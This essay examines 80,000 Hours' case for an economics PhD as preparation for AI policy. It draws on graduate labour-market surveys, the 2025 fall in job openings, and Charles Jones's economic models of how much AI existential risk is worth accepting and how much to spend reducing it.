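# 80,000 Hours' case for an economics PhD as preparation for AI policy

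## What 80,000 Hours recommends and how the advice arose

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good with their work. It is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started it in 2011. According to 80,000 Hours, they were close to finishing at Oxford and had not yet settled on careers. *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours* (80,000 Hours, 2026) gives its aim as getting more talented people working effectively on the world's most pressing problems. It now concentrates on the dangers of advanced AI.

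80,000 Hours' career review *Economics PhDs* describes the economics PhD in the United States as "one of the most attractive graduate programs" and recommends it especially to people who want research jobs, are good at mathematics and have a proven interest in economics research.

The advice often refers to career capital, which 80,000 Hours defines as the skills, connections, credentials and money that can help a person have a bigger impact later. It also refers to option value, the benefit of being able to choose among several paths later, when more is known. A degree that can lead to a university, a central bank or a consultancy has more option value than one that leads only to a university.

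Global priorities research asks which problems and interventions do the most good, and draws mainly on economics and philosophy. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford worked on such questions from 2018 until it closed in July 2025. It covered subjects as varied as animal welfare, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) and economic growth under transformative AI. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI policy, which some writers call AI governance, consists of the rules, institutions and decisions, in governments and companies, that shape how people build and use AI.

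### The degree

According to 80,000 Hours, a US economics PhD usually takes five to seven years. Students spend the first two on classes and the rest on a dissertation, and they usually have to teach as well. At the end, most look for work through Job Openings for Economists (JOE), the American Economic Association's central listing, which includes many government and think-tank jobs as well as academic ones.

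Admission depends heavily on mathematics. Most programmes want at least 165 out of 170 on the quantitative section of the GRE, the standard entrance test for American graduate schools, and applicants who score below 160 are very unlikely to get in. Applicants also need a grade average of 3.5 or more and excellent letters from academics, preferably well-known ones. They do not need a first degree in economics, but those from a non-quantitative background can expect to spend one to three years retraining. PhD students work 50 to 80 hours a week, with the longest hours in the first year.

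### From a phone call to a recommendation

The advice goes back to a call in October 2013 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. According to the notes, published as *The value of economics PhDs*, 80,000 Hours chose him because he was a like-minded economics professor whom it already knew. The notes do not mention AI, although Hanson was also a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the existential risks of AI, according to 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*.

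Hanson told his interviewers that the main reason to take the degree is to become an economics professor. It can also help someone get a job at a think tank, a government agency, the World Bank or a consultancy. He ranked professorships as the most prestigious and hardest to get, followed by think-tank jobs and then government jobs, and he thought it generally easier to move down this ranking than up. The later claim about fallback jobs makes sense given this ranking, because someone who trains for the hardest job to get can still pursue the easier ones.

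He also thought that a firm grasp of basic economics, built up over years of practice, was very valuable for understanding how the social world works. 80,000 Hours repeated this point in its review in nearly the same words, but left out Hanson's qualification that learning much more advanced economics brings strongly diminishing returns. That qualification counts against the recommendation, since a doctorate mostly teaches advanced economics. A would-be professor still needs the credential, but for someone who mainly wants the way of thinking, Hanson's remark suggests a shorter course of study. The interviewers had included a question about whether most of the value is in pure credentials on the list they sent him beforehand, but the notes record no answer. The call also did not cover acceptance rates, tenure rates or the share of graduates in each line of work.

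80,000 Hours had collected some figures on that last point in August, before the call, and published them in November. It discussed flexibility most plainly in *Career Opportunities for Economics PhDs*, where the staff wrote that they had "some reasons to think" the degree a particularly good way to build career capital and keep one's options open. To check, they went through the latest placement records of ten US programmes, covering 232 first jobs, and found most graduates in universities and the rest mainly in government and companies. They acknowledged that first jobs reveal little about later careers and that they lacked information on how useful the degree is for high-impact work outside academia. They proposed to find out what jobs earlier graduates now hold and to identify the careers that require or reward an economics PhD.

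Noah Smith, a finance professor at Stony Brook University, had made a much more forceful case on his blog in May 2013, arguing that economics is the best PhD a person can get. He wrote that laboratory sciences demand years of brutal hours on somebody else's project and offer a poor chance of a permanent post afterwards, and that literature, history and theoretical physics suit only people who love the subject and expect no job in it. He favored economics mainly for its job prospects. Graduates of even a middle-ranked department, he wrote, are almost certain to find well-paid work related to economics. Some get a tenure-track post, a university job that can become permanent after a review some years in, and the others go into consulting, finance or government. He attributed this to the profession's well-run central job market, demand from consultancies and banks, and the growth of business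 schools that hire economists.

He had other reasons too. Economics students mostly pay their way by teaching, so they don't depend on a professor's grant and can start their own research early. The field is intellectually varied. Failing also does little harm, because students who don't pass the preliminary exams (perhaps a quarter or fewer at the University of Michigan) leave with a master's degree.

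Smith relied largely on his own impressions, with Michigan as his chief example, and admitted that he had no data on lower-ranked schools. He compared the economics PhD with other doctorates. When a reader objected that a middle-class job at the end does not make a PhD a good investment, Smith agreed and pointed to the "if you get a PhD" in his title. He also expected the economics PhD to lose its appeal within five to ten years, a period that ended in 2023, because people bid up the price of anything they notice is undervalued.

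In December 2013, the 80,000 Hours post *Economics PhD the only one worth getting?* relayed a version of this argument, including its forecast. The staff found the argument interesting but cautioned that they would need to investigate much more before calling the path especially promising for their readers.

Eighteen months later, 80,000 Hours recommended the economics PhD in a review published on 17 June 2015, one of several by Roman Duda that month. Duda had a master's degree in philosophy from Oxford and had worked at two start-ups, according to 80,000 Hours' *Author archive*. In the original version of the review, *Economics PhDs*, Duda (2015) wrote that people who finish the degree have a high chance of getting a good research job. The current version does not include Smith's forecast of decline.

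### What changed after 2015

*Why an economics PhD might be the best graduate program*, 80,000 Hours' June 2015 announcement, reproduces the original summary, which referred to a "good research job in academia or policy" and described both fields as promising areas for social impact. The current version calls the job "impactful" instead and adds a sentence calling academic economics one of the best ways to conduct and promote global priorities research. AI policy appears further down, as another priority area open to academic economists and as a reason to apply for coaching. The fallback jobs in companies, the GRE threshold and the interest in research are unchanged since 2015.

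Other dates fit this order of events. Duda's profile of global priorities research as a problem area first appeared in April 2016, ten months after the economics review. The current text of the review also cites the Global Priorities Institute, founded in 2018, so someone revised it in that year or later. It seems that 80,000 Hours first recommended the degree as good general training for research and added the arguments about global priorities and AI later, rather than starting by asking what training would best suit AI policy. The later arguments may still be sound.

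### The argument

The review contains no formal argument. Its reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. People who complete the degree have a high chance of a research job in academia or policy.
2. Good fallback jobs exist for those who do not get such a job or do not want one.
3. Economists are free to choose important topics.
4. Economics bears on global priorities and on AI policy.
5. For people who fit, these benefits outweigh five to seven years of low pay and little feedback.

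The claim that an economics PhD is flexible rests on the research jobs and fallback jobs it makes available. 80,000 Hours supports both with employment surveys, in which more than half of new graduates enter academia and very few economists with doctorates are unemployed. It uses the phrase "option value" for a separate advantage, a professor's freedom to move between research topics. A central bank economist, for example, may have excellent prospects of changing employer but little say over what to study.

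80,000 Hours bases its claim that economists are free to choose their topics mainly on a remark by the economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in a footnote. Caplan asks what other profession gives so much freedom and says some economists do work that amounts to history or philosophy, but adds that they probably need to stick to more conventional topics until they get tenure. Those who get tenure therefore gain full freedom more than a decade after starting the PhD. PhD students still have considerable choice over their dissertations, although 80,000 Hours has heard of pressure to pick subjects that will publish well and impress employers.

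The premise about global priorities and AI gets the least support. On global priorities, 80,000 Hours suggests the economics of existential risk and of "long-term trajectory change", meaning lasting shifts in how well the future goes. On AI, it says only that "the macroeconomics, political economy and industrial organisation of AI" will matter for informed policy. The list is sensible, since macroeconomics deals with economy-wide growth, wages and employment, political economy with how interests and power shape policy, and industrial organisation with competition among firms, including, here, those that build AI. But 80,000 Hours gives no example of a finding or policy that came out of such work, and it names no economist who works on AI risk. Hanson appears only as an interviewee and a source on policy advice, and Caplan only in the footnote on academic freedom. If this premise failed, the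 case would be roughly the one made in 2015, for a secure and well-regarded research degree with no particular connection to AI.

The review doesn't calculate whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which is a matter of judgement. Its comparisons of jobs and pay are between economists and people with other doctorates, as Smith's were. This helps readers who have already decided to do a PhD and are choosing a subject. It is less useful to someone deciding between a PhD and five years of work, because the review doesn't estimate what the same able person could do with that time.

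### Age and standing of the review

80,000 Hours labels the review "based on a shallow investigation", which consisted of the interview with Hanson and some reading. The unemployment and salary figures date from 2013, the breakdown of students by specialism from 2014, and the survey of new graduates' jobs from 2015–16. The 80,000 Hours archive on the economics PhD lists seven posts, the last a February 2016 interview with the founder of a student group. The archive includes neither of the follow-up studies proposed in 2013.

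80,000 Hours has since changed its focus. In April 2025 it announced, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is, broadly, an AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The change followed from the organisation's AI timelines, its estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. The staff originally wrote that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. In early 2026 they replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade", explaining that they now consider 2030 to 2035 more likely than any earlier date. They said they would leave existing articles up and expected to publish nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI.

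Under that policy, the review's presence on the site is weak evidence that anyone at 80,000 Hours would write it today, though it doesn't suggest a retraction either. The archive contains no newer review of economics as a route into AI policy, although one would suit the new focus well. The site's menu now features nine AI-related career paths but omits global priorities research, which the review still lists as a priority path.

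The organisation's current career guide is a better indication of its views. *Which jobs best advance your career?* advises readers choosing a graduate programme to ask how useful it is to their longer-term plans, how well the subject fits them, and how good the back-up options are. Economics has good back-up options because economists can move into public policy and the other social sciences more easily than people can move the other way. The guide lists it among the subjects worth considering, along with computer science, physics and statistics. But the guide is much warier of doctorates in general than the review is, and points out that a one- or two-year master's in a subject like economics can open up technical jobs. In a separate piece for 80,000 Hours, Todd advises caution about starting any training as long as a PhD or a medical degree. The organisation also used to urge people who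 were unsure of their path to build career capital that is useful in many kinds of job, but has since played this advice down, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good.

80,000 Hours' *Specialist knowledge relevant to a top problem* rates economics as valuable in a huge range of roles when combined with another skill set, and still links to the PhD review. *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* puts economics, "especially the understanding of growth and automation", in a secondary list of specialisms that are valuable but less targeted at the most crucial gaps. The main list includes AI governance, which the guide describes as a field that overlaps with economics and law, where few people have more than a couple of years' experience and a newcomer can reach the forefront relatively quickly.

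## Flexibility: where economics PhDs find work

Whether the degree is as flexible as the review claims depends on who hires its graduates. 80,000 Hours names five kinds of employer: universities first, then government bodies such as the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, think tanks and research organisations such as RAND, international organisations such as the World Bank, and, as a fallback, companies.

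Two figures are the main evidence that graduates find such jobs. In the University of Arkansas's 2015–16 survey of the job market for new economists, 62.8% of the graduates who found work did so in academia. In 2013, only 0.8% of people with economics doctorates were unemployed, the lowest rate for any science or engineering doctorate. 80,000 Hours infers that someone with the degree is "nearly guaranteed a job".

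### The unemployment rate

The 0.8% covers everyone who holds the degree, and most of them finished years ago. In 2023, about 32,600 people with economics doctorates lived in the United States, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers*. About 27,950 had jobs, 4,150 had retired and 200 were unemployed, an unemployment rate of 0.7%. In the latest Arkansas survey, 41 new graduates had looked for work without finding it. Adding them to the 2023 unemployed would raise the rate to about 0.9%, so a single year's graduates could do quite badly without changing the national rate much.

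The rate also counts any job as employment, whether or not it requires a doctorate. It covers only people living in the United States, so it excludes foreign graduates who go home because they can't find an American job.

The salary figures have a similar problem. 80,000 Hours gives median "starting salaries" for 2013 of $137,000 in government, $135,000 in nonprofits and $148,000 in companies, but the table it cites covers all doctoral scientists and engineers in full-time work, not just beginners. The fallback jobs do seem to pay well compared with universities, where the median was $108,000.

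### What new graduates find

The Arkansas survey is better evidence because it covers people who have just finished their PhDs. The current edition, *Survey of the Labor Market for New Ph.D. Hires in Economics* (Kamal, Jebaraj and Kali, 2026), reports on 394 new PhDs who sought work for the 2025–26 academic year. By 31 August 2025, 353 of them (89.6%) had found work. Of those 353, 56.7% had gone to academic institutions, which is about 200 people, or about half of everyone who looked. Like the 56.7%, the 62.8% in the 80,000 Hours review leaves out graduates who found no job, so it overstates a new graduate's chance of an academic job.

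Nine in ten graduates finding work is a good result, but not a near guarantee after five to seven years of training. The chances also depend on the department. Of graduates from the top 30 departments, 94% (191 of 204) found work, compared with an implied 85% (162 of 190) from the others. Only 11 of the 18 Black graduates in the survey found jobs, but that group is too small to conclude much from.

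About half of the top-department graduates who found work took jobs outside academia, compared with roughly a third of those from other departments. This doesn't fit well with Hanson's ranking, in which a professorship is the top job and other jobs are fallbacks. Some graduates with the best academic prospects may prefer to work at a central bank or a company. Others may have failed to get the university job they wanted. The survey has no information on their preferences.

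The survey has serious limits. Only 147 of the 473 organisations that received the questionnaire (31.1%) returned it, and only 59 departments supplied figures on their job seekers. More than half of those job seekers came from top-30 departments, which probably makes the overall result look better than the typical graduate's prospects. Departments with poor results also have less reason to reply. Changes over time are hard to interpret, because only 85 of the 147 respondents had answered the year before. The academic share rose from 50.8% to 56.7% in that year, still below the 62.8% of a decade ago, but neither change necessarily reflects a real shift in where economists work.

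"Academic" also covers very different jobs. The organisations that replied had hired 125 new PhDs whom Kamal and colleagues class as tenure-track, but 14 went to the Federal Reserve Board and four to RAND. That leaves 107 tenure-track hires at universities and colleges, compared with 66 hires off the tenure track. If the graduates surveyed split the same way, about three in ten of all job seekers got a tenure-track post at a university or college. This estimate is rough because the employers who replied also hired from departments that didn't reply, some of them abroad.

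New tenure-track staff received an average of $130,650 for nine months, compared with $84,370 for those off the tenure track. A tenure-track job is not always a research job, however. Of the 107 hires, 42 went to institutions without a doctoral programme, where the normal load is about five courses a year, compared with four at institutions that have one, and new staff are less likely to get a reduction. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many economists end up in academic jobs with a lot of teaching and little time for research.

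Departments' placement records, which 80,000 Hours used for its 2013 count of first jobs, can leave unclear whether a post is temporary or tenure-track. For *Where Do PhD Economists Land?*, García-Guzmán collected more than 18,000 first jobs from the placement pages of 82 departments. He counts a job as tenure-track if the page gives only the name of a university. He warns that some departments don't label temporary posts consistently, so the tenure-track share may be too high.

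That leaves about 153 graduates who found work outside academia. Kamal and colleagues don't divide them among government, think tanks, international organisations and companies, so their survey doesn't show how many got research jobs in policy. The claim of a "high chance" of a research job in academia or policy is plausible on these numbers, but no figure supports the part about policy.

### The fall in openings in 2025

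Those graduates had found their jobs by August 2025, but the next class faced a much worse market. In Marginal Revolution's *Economics job market update* (2025), the economist John List summarised the American Economic Association's job-listings data and called the market the toughest for PhD economists in recent memory.

| Type of job | Listings in 2025 compared with 2024 | Compared with the COVID period |
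|---|---|---|
| All JOE listings | down 20% | down 19% |
| Full-time academic, United States | down 33% | no figure |
| Academic, other countries | down 13% | down 25% |
| All non-academic | down 27% | down 45% |
| US federal government | down 71% | down 79% |
| Consulting, research, banking and finance | steady at the level of recent years | no figure |

Job listings are an imperfect measure of hiring, since one listing can lead to several hires or none. But university departments' hiring plans also suggest a decline. In *Survey of hiring plans of U.S. Economics Departments*, Cawley, Perlman and colleagues (2025) asked department heads in September and October 2025 how many assistant professors they expected to hire that season. Economics departments expected to hire an average of 0.52, compared with the 0.69 they hired the year before and 0.81 the year before that. About 30% of the departments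 were under a hiring freeze. Most of those expected the freeze to outlast the season, and none expected it to lift in time to hire that season. About a third of the departments contacted responded at all, a rate similar to the Arkansas survey's.

Departments that award doctorates expected to cut hiring the most, to 0.66 people each. That is 0.40 fewer than the year before, a drop of more than a third. Departments that teach only undergraduates expected almost no change, although List's figures show that listings at liberal arts colleges also fell by about a third. If the department heads were right, the largest losses were in the posts with the least teaching, which are best suited to the research that 80,000 Hours has in mind.

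The employers in the Arkansas survey were also cautious, expecting to make 98 tenure-track hires for 2026–27, after 125 the year before, at an average salary 5.3% lower. Such forecasts can be too low. A year earlier, a somewhat different group of employers had expected 37 hires off the tenure track, and the actual number reported was 66.

A graduate's specialism narrows the choice further. Departments that replied to the Arkansas survey had 38 labour economics students about to look for work, while employers planned four tenure-track hires in that field. Public economics, which deals with taxation and government spending, had 17 students and no planned tenure-track posts. Mathematical and quantitative methods had 11 students and 14 posts. These figures aren't ratios of applicants to jobs, because the students and posts come from different sets of institutions and another 16 posts were in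 general economics. But they suggest that an economist who is flexible in principle may have few openings in their dissertation subject.

The wider American job market had improved by autumn 2026. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, puts the job openings rate at 4.6% in October, up from 4% in December 2025, led by finance and professional services. The rise is mildly encouraging for economists who want company jobs, but the rate covers workers of every kind and has no bearing on university or federal posts. For economists specifically, the American Economic Association's *Committee on the Job Market* page links to graphs of JOE listings that the association updates weekly.

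### Why it matters that openings fell together

A degree that leads to several kinds of job protects a graduate only if those jobs don't all become scarce at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a graduate would accept either a university post or a federal one, and that each kind has an 80% chance of being open to her in any year. If the two vary independently, the chance that both are closed is 20% × 20% = 4%, so she finds at least one open 96% of the time. If they are always open or closed together, she finds one open only 80% of the time, and being willing to take the second kind of job doesn't improve her chances.

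Real cases lie in between. If *r* is the correlation between the two, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they always move together, her chance of finding at least one open is 0.96 − 0.16*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, her chance is 88%.

The number of destinations in the review is weak evidence of flexibility, because adding more employers doesn't help if they all stop hiring at the same time. If five kinds of job each had a 0.8 probability of being open in a given year, and were independent, all five would be closed about once in 3,000 years. If they always opened and closed together, all five would be closed one year in five.

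In 2025, university posts fell by a third and federal posts collapsed. The two declines together count against the claim of flexibility more than either would alone. If only one sector had cut hiring, disappointed candidates could have turned to the other, but candidates from both were looking for alternatives at the same time.

The two falls also had related causes. Cawley and colleagues describe four shocks to universities in 2025: a higher tax on large endowments, cut or suspended federal research grants, lower federal payments for research overheads, and more difficulty for foreign students in getting visas. Federal hiring collapsed, according to List, because of the government shutdown and the cuts made by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. All of these came from the federal government, which provides much of the money for both American universities and federal agencies,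 so there is reason to expect their hiring to fall together again when it cuts back. But one bad year cannot establish how strong the correlation is.

To the extent that the claim holds up, it does so because of company jobs. If university and federal jobs in the example always move together but company jobs vary independently of both, again with a 0.8 probability of being open, the graduate's chance of finding something open goes back up to 96%. Openings in consulting and finance held steady in 2025, but they may still have been harder to get, because they also had to serve candidates whom universities and agencies would have hired in a better year. How long this fallback lasts also depends on how much of economists' work AI takes over.

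An economics PhD still offers a wide choice of jobs to someone who would be content in a bank or a consultancy. It is less flexible for someone who wants to do public-interest research on AI policy, whose main options are universities, government and think tanks. List's figures show universities and government contracting at the same time. AI companies also hire economists, but mostly senior ones.

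### How the degree compares with others

Most graduates still find work, even if it isn't the work they trained for. A 20% fall in listings need not reduce employment by 20%, because graduates can take temporary research posts, go abroad or find jobs that never appear on JOE. People with doctorates also fared fairly well in the last long downturn. According to Inside Higher Ed, unemployment among all holders of research doctorates in science, engineering and health was 2.4% in 2010 and 2.1% in 2013, a third of that year's rate for the general population aged 25 or over. These rates, like the one for economists, mostly describe people with established careers.

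Someone who starts the degree in autumn 2027 would be looking for work between 2032 and 2034, and university and federal hiring may well have recovered by then. The size of the 2025 drop in hiring therefore matters less to them than how often such drops happen and how many kinds of employer they affect.

Other fields have suffered too, since grant cuts and visa problems affect whole universities. In 2023, before the decline, the unemployment rate was 0.7% for economics and psychology, 1.1% for political science and 1.3% for physics, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Unemployment rate among U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers*. It was 0.4% for sociology, which lacks economics' reputation for easy employment. The center's 2019 figures were 1.0% for economics, 1.4% for political science and 1.3% for physics.

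Economics had one of the lower unemployment rates in both 2013 and 2023, but it had the lowest only in 2013. Given the margins of error, the 2023 differences between economics and the other four fields are small enough that they could be due to chance. Nearly all people with economics PhDs have work, as do nearly all sociologists and physicists. Economics may still have an edge in the quality and pay of jobs outside universities, which an unemployment rate doesn't measure.

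## Relevance: what economists contribute to global priorities research and AI policy

One of the subjects that 80,000 Hours suggests is the economics of existential risk. Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford, provides a clear example in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He asks how long a society should keep using an AI that makes everyone much richer but might also kill everyone. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version in 2024.

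### How long to use a dangerous technology

Suppose that AI raises the growth of consumption to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, and that each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. Write *g* for the growth rate, *δ* for the yearly risk and *T* for the number of years of use. Consumption per person then grows from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*). Let *u*(*c*) be the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from consuming *c*, with death counted as zero. Society should choose the *T* that makes this product as large as possible:

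e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

One more year of use costs *δ* × *u*(*c*), the risk of losing everything times what there is to lose. It brings in *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the benefit of one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the cost and the gain are equal, which happens when

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / *δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because standard estimates of the value of a year of life are about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The right side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Society should therefore keep using the AI until people are so rich that they value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

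How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. With today's consumption set to 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when ln *c* = 4, or when consumption has grown about 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

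When the coefficient is 2, there is a limit to how far consumption can raise well-being. The value of a year of life is then 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, a rise in consumption of only 57%. Society should stop after about 4.5 years, having run a 4% risk. With a coefficient of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years.

The yearly risk matters just as much. At 2% a year, *g*/*δ* is 5, below today's 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the coefficient. The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", and economists have no special means of finding the true risk.

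This first model assumes that consumption stays flat without AI. In a second model, Jones assumes 2% growth without AI and a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts it. He then works out the largest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings 10% growth and doubles lifespans | AI brings unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
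| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than unlimited wealth does. People who already consume a lot gain little from consuming more, but an extra century of life is the same kind of benefit as the life they put at risk. Giving more weight to future generations can raise the acceptable risk further, because they would live longer too, which is surprising if you expect concern for the distant future to favour caution.

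Jones acknowledges two large omissions. The model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer, which might be better for society. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject. The model is useful because it shows which disagreements matter. Two people who agree about the risk from AI can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much extra wealth is worth, or about whether AI will cure diseases.

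### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of income should go towards making it safer. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita.

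His baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction ten years from now. He also assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending one full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. These figures exclude future generations, and including just one, the same size as today's population, raises the baseline spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

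In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend is nothing, because the risk is very small or the money does little to reduce it. The best amount in the baseline case would also be zero if spending were five times less effective. Jones has government figures for the value of a life, but he has to assume how much each dollar reduces the risk. The paper is more convincing as an argument that a modest risk would justify serious spending than as an estimate of how much to spend.

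### The economics of AI policy

There is recent work in or near all three fields that 80,000 Hours lists for AI policy, although some of the newest comes from an AI company.

In macroeconomics, Peter McCrory, chief economist of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated how much current models could add to productivity growth. His team looked at how long people's real tasks take with Claude, the company's model, and extended the results to the whole economy. Zhao (2026), reporting for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, puts the estimate at 1.8 percentage points a year if the gains spread over the next decade. That would roughly double the 1.7% long-run growth that the Congressional Budget Office expects. In McCrory's most extreme scenario, workers' share of national income falls by about 15 percentage points from 60%.

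The estimate also bears on existential risk. In Jones's first model, AI is worth using only if the yearly risk is less than a sixth of the growth it brings. The limit is about 1.7% a year for growth of 10%, but only 0.3% for growth of 1.8 percentage points. Economists who study ordinary productivity therefore supply one of the two numbers needed for the existential-risk argument.

For political economy, the nearest example is *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, and Todd Lensman. They ask how quickly society should adopt a technology that could bring both large benefits and large harms. According to Jones's summary, they use a theoretical model to find that delay can be best if the harms are hard to reverse. This addresses what a government should aim for, but not how companies and voters would divert it from that aim, which is the more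 political half of the subject. Jones ends his spending paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, but doesn't try to answer.

McCrory has also described a result related to industrial organisation. When AI agents bargained with each other, the stronger models consistently got better terms from the weaker ones, and people didn't notice the imbalance. If that holds in real markets, access to the best model could become a new source of market power, which competition authorities already deal with in other forms.

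The most direct evidence for policymakers may come from labour economics, which 80,000 Hours doesn't list. In August 2026, researchers revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of AI and employment, using a larger dataset. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that they found no widespread displacement of workers, but that the employment gap for young workers had widened to 19%.

### Who does the work, and whether it takes a PhD

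Jones writes about both existential risk and growth, and has studied how the "weak links" in a process, the steps that slow down the rest, could limit growth even when AI does much of the work. Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia, focuses on growth and jobs under transformative AI. Philip Trammell, a former affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, has worked on both risk and growth. He and Korinek surveyed the theory of growth under transformative AI. With Leopold Aschenbrenner, he studied whether humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to create great dangers but not yet rich enough to spend what it should on safety. They suggest that faster growth may be safer because it shortens that period.

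Kevin Kuruc's career is closer to what a typical reader of the review could hope for. After a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, in a department ranked around 25th, he had job offers from the University of Oklahoma and the research department of India's central bank. He became a tenure-track professor at Oklahoma in 2019. By his own account, he spent 45% of his time on research, taught two courses a semester and worked mainly on questions at least loosely connected to global priorities. His papers include one with the economist Maya Eden on population size and income per person. He wrote that his department cared only that he published, though he had little choice over where to live. His case shows that an economist can do this kind of research without a post at a famous university, but not how often it works out.

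All four have doctorates in economics, but it is less clear whether their conclusions required one. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, also argues from standard cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the interests of future generations. The Global Priorities Institute lists the chapter under philosophy. The mathematics in Jones's first model requires no more than calculus. His training shows more in the choice of utility function, the use of research on the value of life, and the second model. His training also helps him get a hearing. His slides show that he based a January 2025 talk at the International Monetary Fund largely on these papers.

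The case for the doctorate is stronger for work that estimates AI's effects on productivity or employment. This work requires separating those effects from everything else that changes at the same time, which is a large part of what economists learn in graduate school.

### The two organisations in the review

80,000 Hours gives two examples of organisations that try to shift economists towards the most pressing problems, the Global Priorities Institute and the Forethought Foundation, but both have closed. The foundation, which William MacAskill founded in 2018 and which worked closely with the institute, shut in 2024, according to the EA Forum's entry *Forethought Foundation*. MacAskill then co-founded a new group called Forethought, which studies how to handle the arrival of very advanced AI. It planned to stay small and publish mostly on its own website, so it is a poor substitute for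 an institute that worked to interest university economists in these questions.

The institute ran a programme for economics students who had not yet started a doctorate, and 14 of them went on to universities including Stanford, MIT, Chicago and the London School of Economics. Its research agendas remain online. But new graduates can no longer apply to either organisation, and have to find a department, think tank or company willing to support the same work.

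### Influence on policy

Even excellent research may not change policy. In his 2013 call with 80,000 Hours, Hanson said that economists rarely advise undecided people. He said that people who favour a policy look for advisers who will argue for it, and that economists mainly provide "ammunition". He saw more room for influence on questions that cut across popular disputes. 80,000 Hours repeats this in its review and guesses that economists can change the conventional wisdom about good policy in the long run.

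On 13 July 2026, four economists released an open letter on AI. They were Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the change and to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

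The letter drew unusual agreement across the political spectrum, with signatures from Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right. It names no specific policy, and Axios attributes its broad support partly to that vagueness. The dispute began over the word "steer". John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Acemoglu replied that AI companies' current aims amount to a plan for displacing people from meaningful work, so a change of direction must come first.

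Much as Hanson would have predicted, economists agreed that the subject was important but divided over government intervention along fairly familiar lines. The letter supports 80,000 Hours' guess about conventional wisdom, since so many prominent economists now treat transformative AI as a serious possibility, but it is not evidence that any government has changed a policy.

Either side could also quote Jones's models selectively. A supporter of rapid development can cite the 29% risk that longer lives would justify, and an opponent can cite the 4.9%.

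Some policymakers do seem to want information, though. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation concerned with AI's effect on workers, says lawmakers are reluctant to act without more data on jobs (Tiku 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Washington Post). The chairman of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh, has also put Jones on a task force on productivity and jobs, which Jones leads with the investor Marc Andreessen and a Microsoft executive (SIEPR, *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*).

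### Economists inside AI companies

By then Jones was on leave from Stanford to work at the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. Korinek had gone to Anthropic before him, joining its economic advisory council in 2025 (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). In March 2026 Anthropic announced that Korinek would take leave from the University of Virginia to lead research on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago announced his move to Google DeepMind on 8 May, according to Blockchain News.

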